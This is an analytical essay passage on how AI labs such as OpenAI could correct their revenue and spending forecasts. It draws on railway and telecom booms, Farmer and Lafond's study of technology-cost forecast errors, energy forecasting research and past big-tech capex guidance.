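In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid enormous amounts of fibre-optic cable, encouraged by a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.5-fold a year. The claim had been roughly true for a brief period around 1995 and 1996, but traffic then went back to doubling about once a year. A company that planned for 12.5-fold growth and got twofold growth would have had an error ratio of 0.16 after one year and 0.03 after two.

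Measured errors in demand forecasts are easier to find for public railways than for booms. Flyvbjerg reports that actual rail passenger numbers were 51% below forecast on average, and that 84% of rail forecasts were off by more than 20% in either direction. Road traffic was 9.5% above forecast on average. If OpenAI's 2027 revenue fell 51% short of the $105 billion it expects, it would take in $51 billion. If it still paid out $145 billion, it would burn $94 billion instead of $40 billion.

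So far, this correction would have made the labs' forecasts less accurate, because revenue at both OpenAI and Anthropic has exceeded expectations. But railway and telecoms companies also grew fast for years before demand fell short of expectations, so the labs' growth so far doesn't rule out the comparison.

A more serious problem is that people choose the members of this class by how they ended. Investors remember railways and fibre-optic cable as booms because of the losses that followed. A fair class would cover every industry whose investment grew several-fold in a few years, including those that eventually found customers. Without those industries, the history of booms shows that demand forecasts can fail badly, but not how often.

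### Correcting a growth rate

Even an uplift drawn from the right class would be poor if it ignored the forecast's horizon. When a quantity grows by a factor of g each year and the forecaster expected h, the error ratio after t years is (g ÷ h)^t, and a fixed percentage can match that ratio on at most one date. For spending that grows 2.3-fold a year, a 62% uplift equals about seven months of growth. That uplift could easily be too large for a forecast of next quarter and far too small for a forecast of 2030.

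OpenAI's February forecast for 2026 needed an uplift of 80% to reach $45 billion, its forecast from the previous September needed 165%, and its forecast from early 2025 needed about 460%. The required correction grew by a factor of roughly 2 to 2.5 for each year of lead time. An uplift that grew at that rate would still have been too large for 2025, because OpenAI's forecasts for that year were close to correct.

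A class of growth forecasts could address this objection, and one already exists for technology costs. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected price and cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and beer, and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. At each point in the past, they measured the growth rate using only the previous five years of data and extended it forward. This produced more than 6,000 forecasts, reaching up to 20 years ahead, that they could check against what happened.

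In their basic model, the variance of the error in the logarithm of cost is approximately:

K² × (t + t² ÷ m)

Here t is the number of years ahead, m is the number of years used to measure the trend, and K is the typical size of a year's surprise. The first term arises because surprises accumulate, and the second because errors in measuring the growth rate compound. Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improved faster had larger surprises, with K equal to about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly change in the logarithm of cost.

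If the same relationship held for OpenAI's compute spending, with its 2.2-fold yearly growth from 2017 to 2024, K would be about 0.62. Roughly two-thirds of outcomes would then fall within these factors of the forecast:

| Years ahead | Factor, growth of 2.2-fold a year | Factor, change of 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 1.3 |

Projected two years ahead from 2024, this trend gives $33 billion for 2026. The expected outcome is 1.5 times as high, well inside the range, so someone who used this method in 2024 would have had no reason to be surprised by OpenAI's acceleration. But a five-year forecast that could easily be six times too high or too low is not much use for signing contracts.

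The true range may be wider still. Farmer and Lafond found that a year of unusually fast change tends to precede another, and allowing for this raises the five-year factor from 6 to about 10. They also chose their 53 technologies using the complete records, so ones that stopped improving early were more likely to be excluded. Their data cover falling costs across whole industries, whereas a few managers decide a lab's spending. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) applies the same kind of test to a rule that relates a product's cost to how much of it companies have made. A similar test on the early spending of fast-growing companies would suit AI labs better.

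Unlike the railway record, this class gives a lab no reason to adjust its central forecast in either direction. Farmer and Lafond found no significant tendency for forecasts up to 11 years ahead to overestimate or underestimate progress. A lab can use the class to decide how wide a range to plan for.

### A lab's own archive

A lab's own records are a better source than any public database, because they show what it forecast and what it later spent. The US Energy Information Administration has a similar record, having published yearly energy projections since the early 1980s. *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) measured the agency's past errors for 18 quantities, such as electricity sales and the price of natural gas, and used them to put ranges around later projections. For all 18, a bell curve fitted to past errors described the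 uncertainty better than the agency's own high and low scenarios did.

Past bias was much less informative. When Kaack and colleagues shifted the agency's projections by the median of its earlier errors, most of them became less accurate. Similar corrections helped British road planners, perhaps because the causes of their underestimates change slowly, while energy markets and policies change a lot. AI labs are probably more like the energy forecasters. OpenAI's burn forecasts were roughly right for 2025 and far too low for 2026, so a correction based on either year would have failed in the other.

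A lab building a useful archive would need to save each forecast on the day it is made, with its exact definition, date and assumed revenue. The lab should also record whether the figure is a forecast, a target or a commitment, and who it was for. Stan could only loosely compare OpenAI's $600 billion with its $856 billion because the descriptions had changed. The archive should include cancelled projects and abandoned plans, or it will make the lab look more accurate than it was.

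The lab could then take the logarithm of each error ratio, group the results by lead time, and split them into price and quantity where possible. Before shifting a new forecast by the average error, it should check whether that shift would have improved the forecasts it made in later years. If not, it should use the errors only to set the width of its range.

The main difficulty is collecting enough independent cases. OpenAI's three forecasts for 2026 share one outcome, so they count as little more than one case. A lab that forecasts its spending one quarter ahead needs five years to collect 20 separate results. If it forecasts three years ahead, collecting 20 results from periods that don't overlap would take 60 years. Cases are easier to collect for data centres, because a company that builds several a year could reach 20 or 30 fairly soon. For long-range spending, labs would have to pool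 their records, perhaps through an auditor or a shared investor that kept the figures confidential.

The big technology companies' capex guidance already provides a very small public reference class. The four cases from 2024 and 2025 have an average error ratio of about 1.19. Applying that ratio to the midpoints of the companies' guidance from the start of 2026 predicts spending of about $238 billion at Amazon, $215 billion at Alphabet and $149 billion at Meta. All four cases come from years in which demand for AI was booming, so the correction could easily be in the wrong direction in the first year that demand falls.
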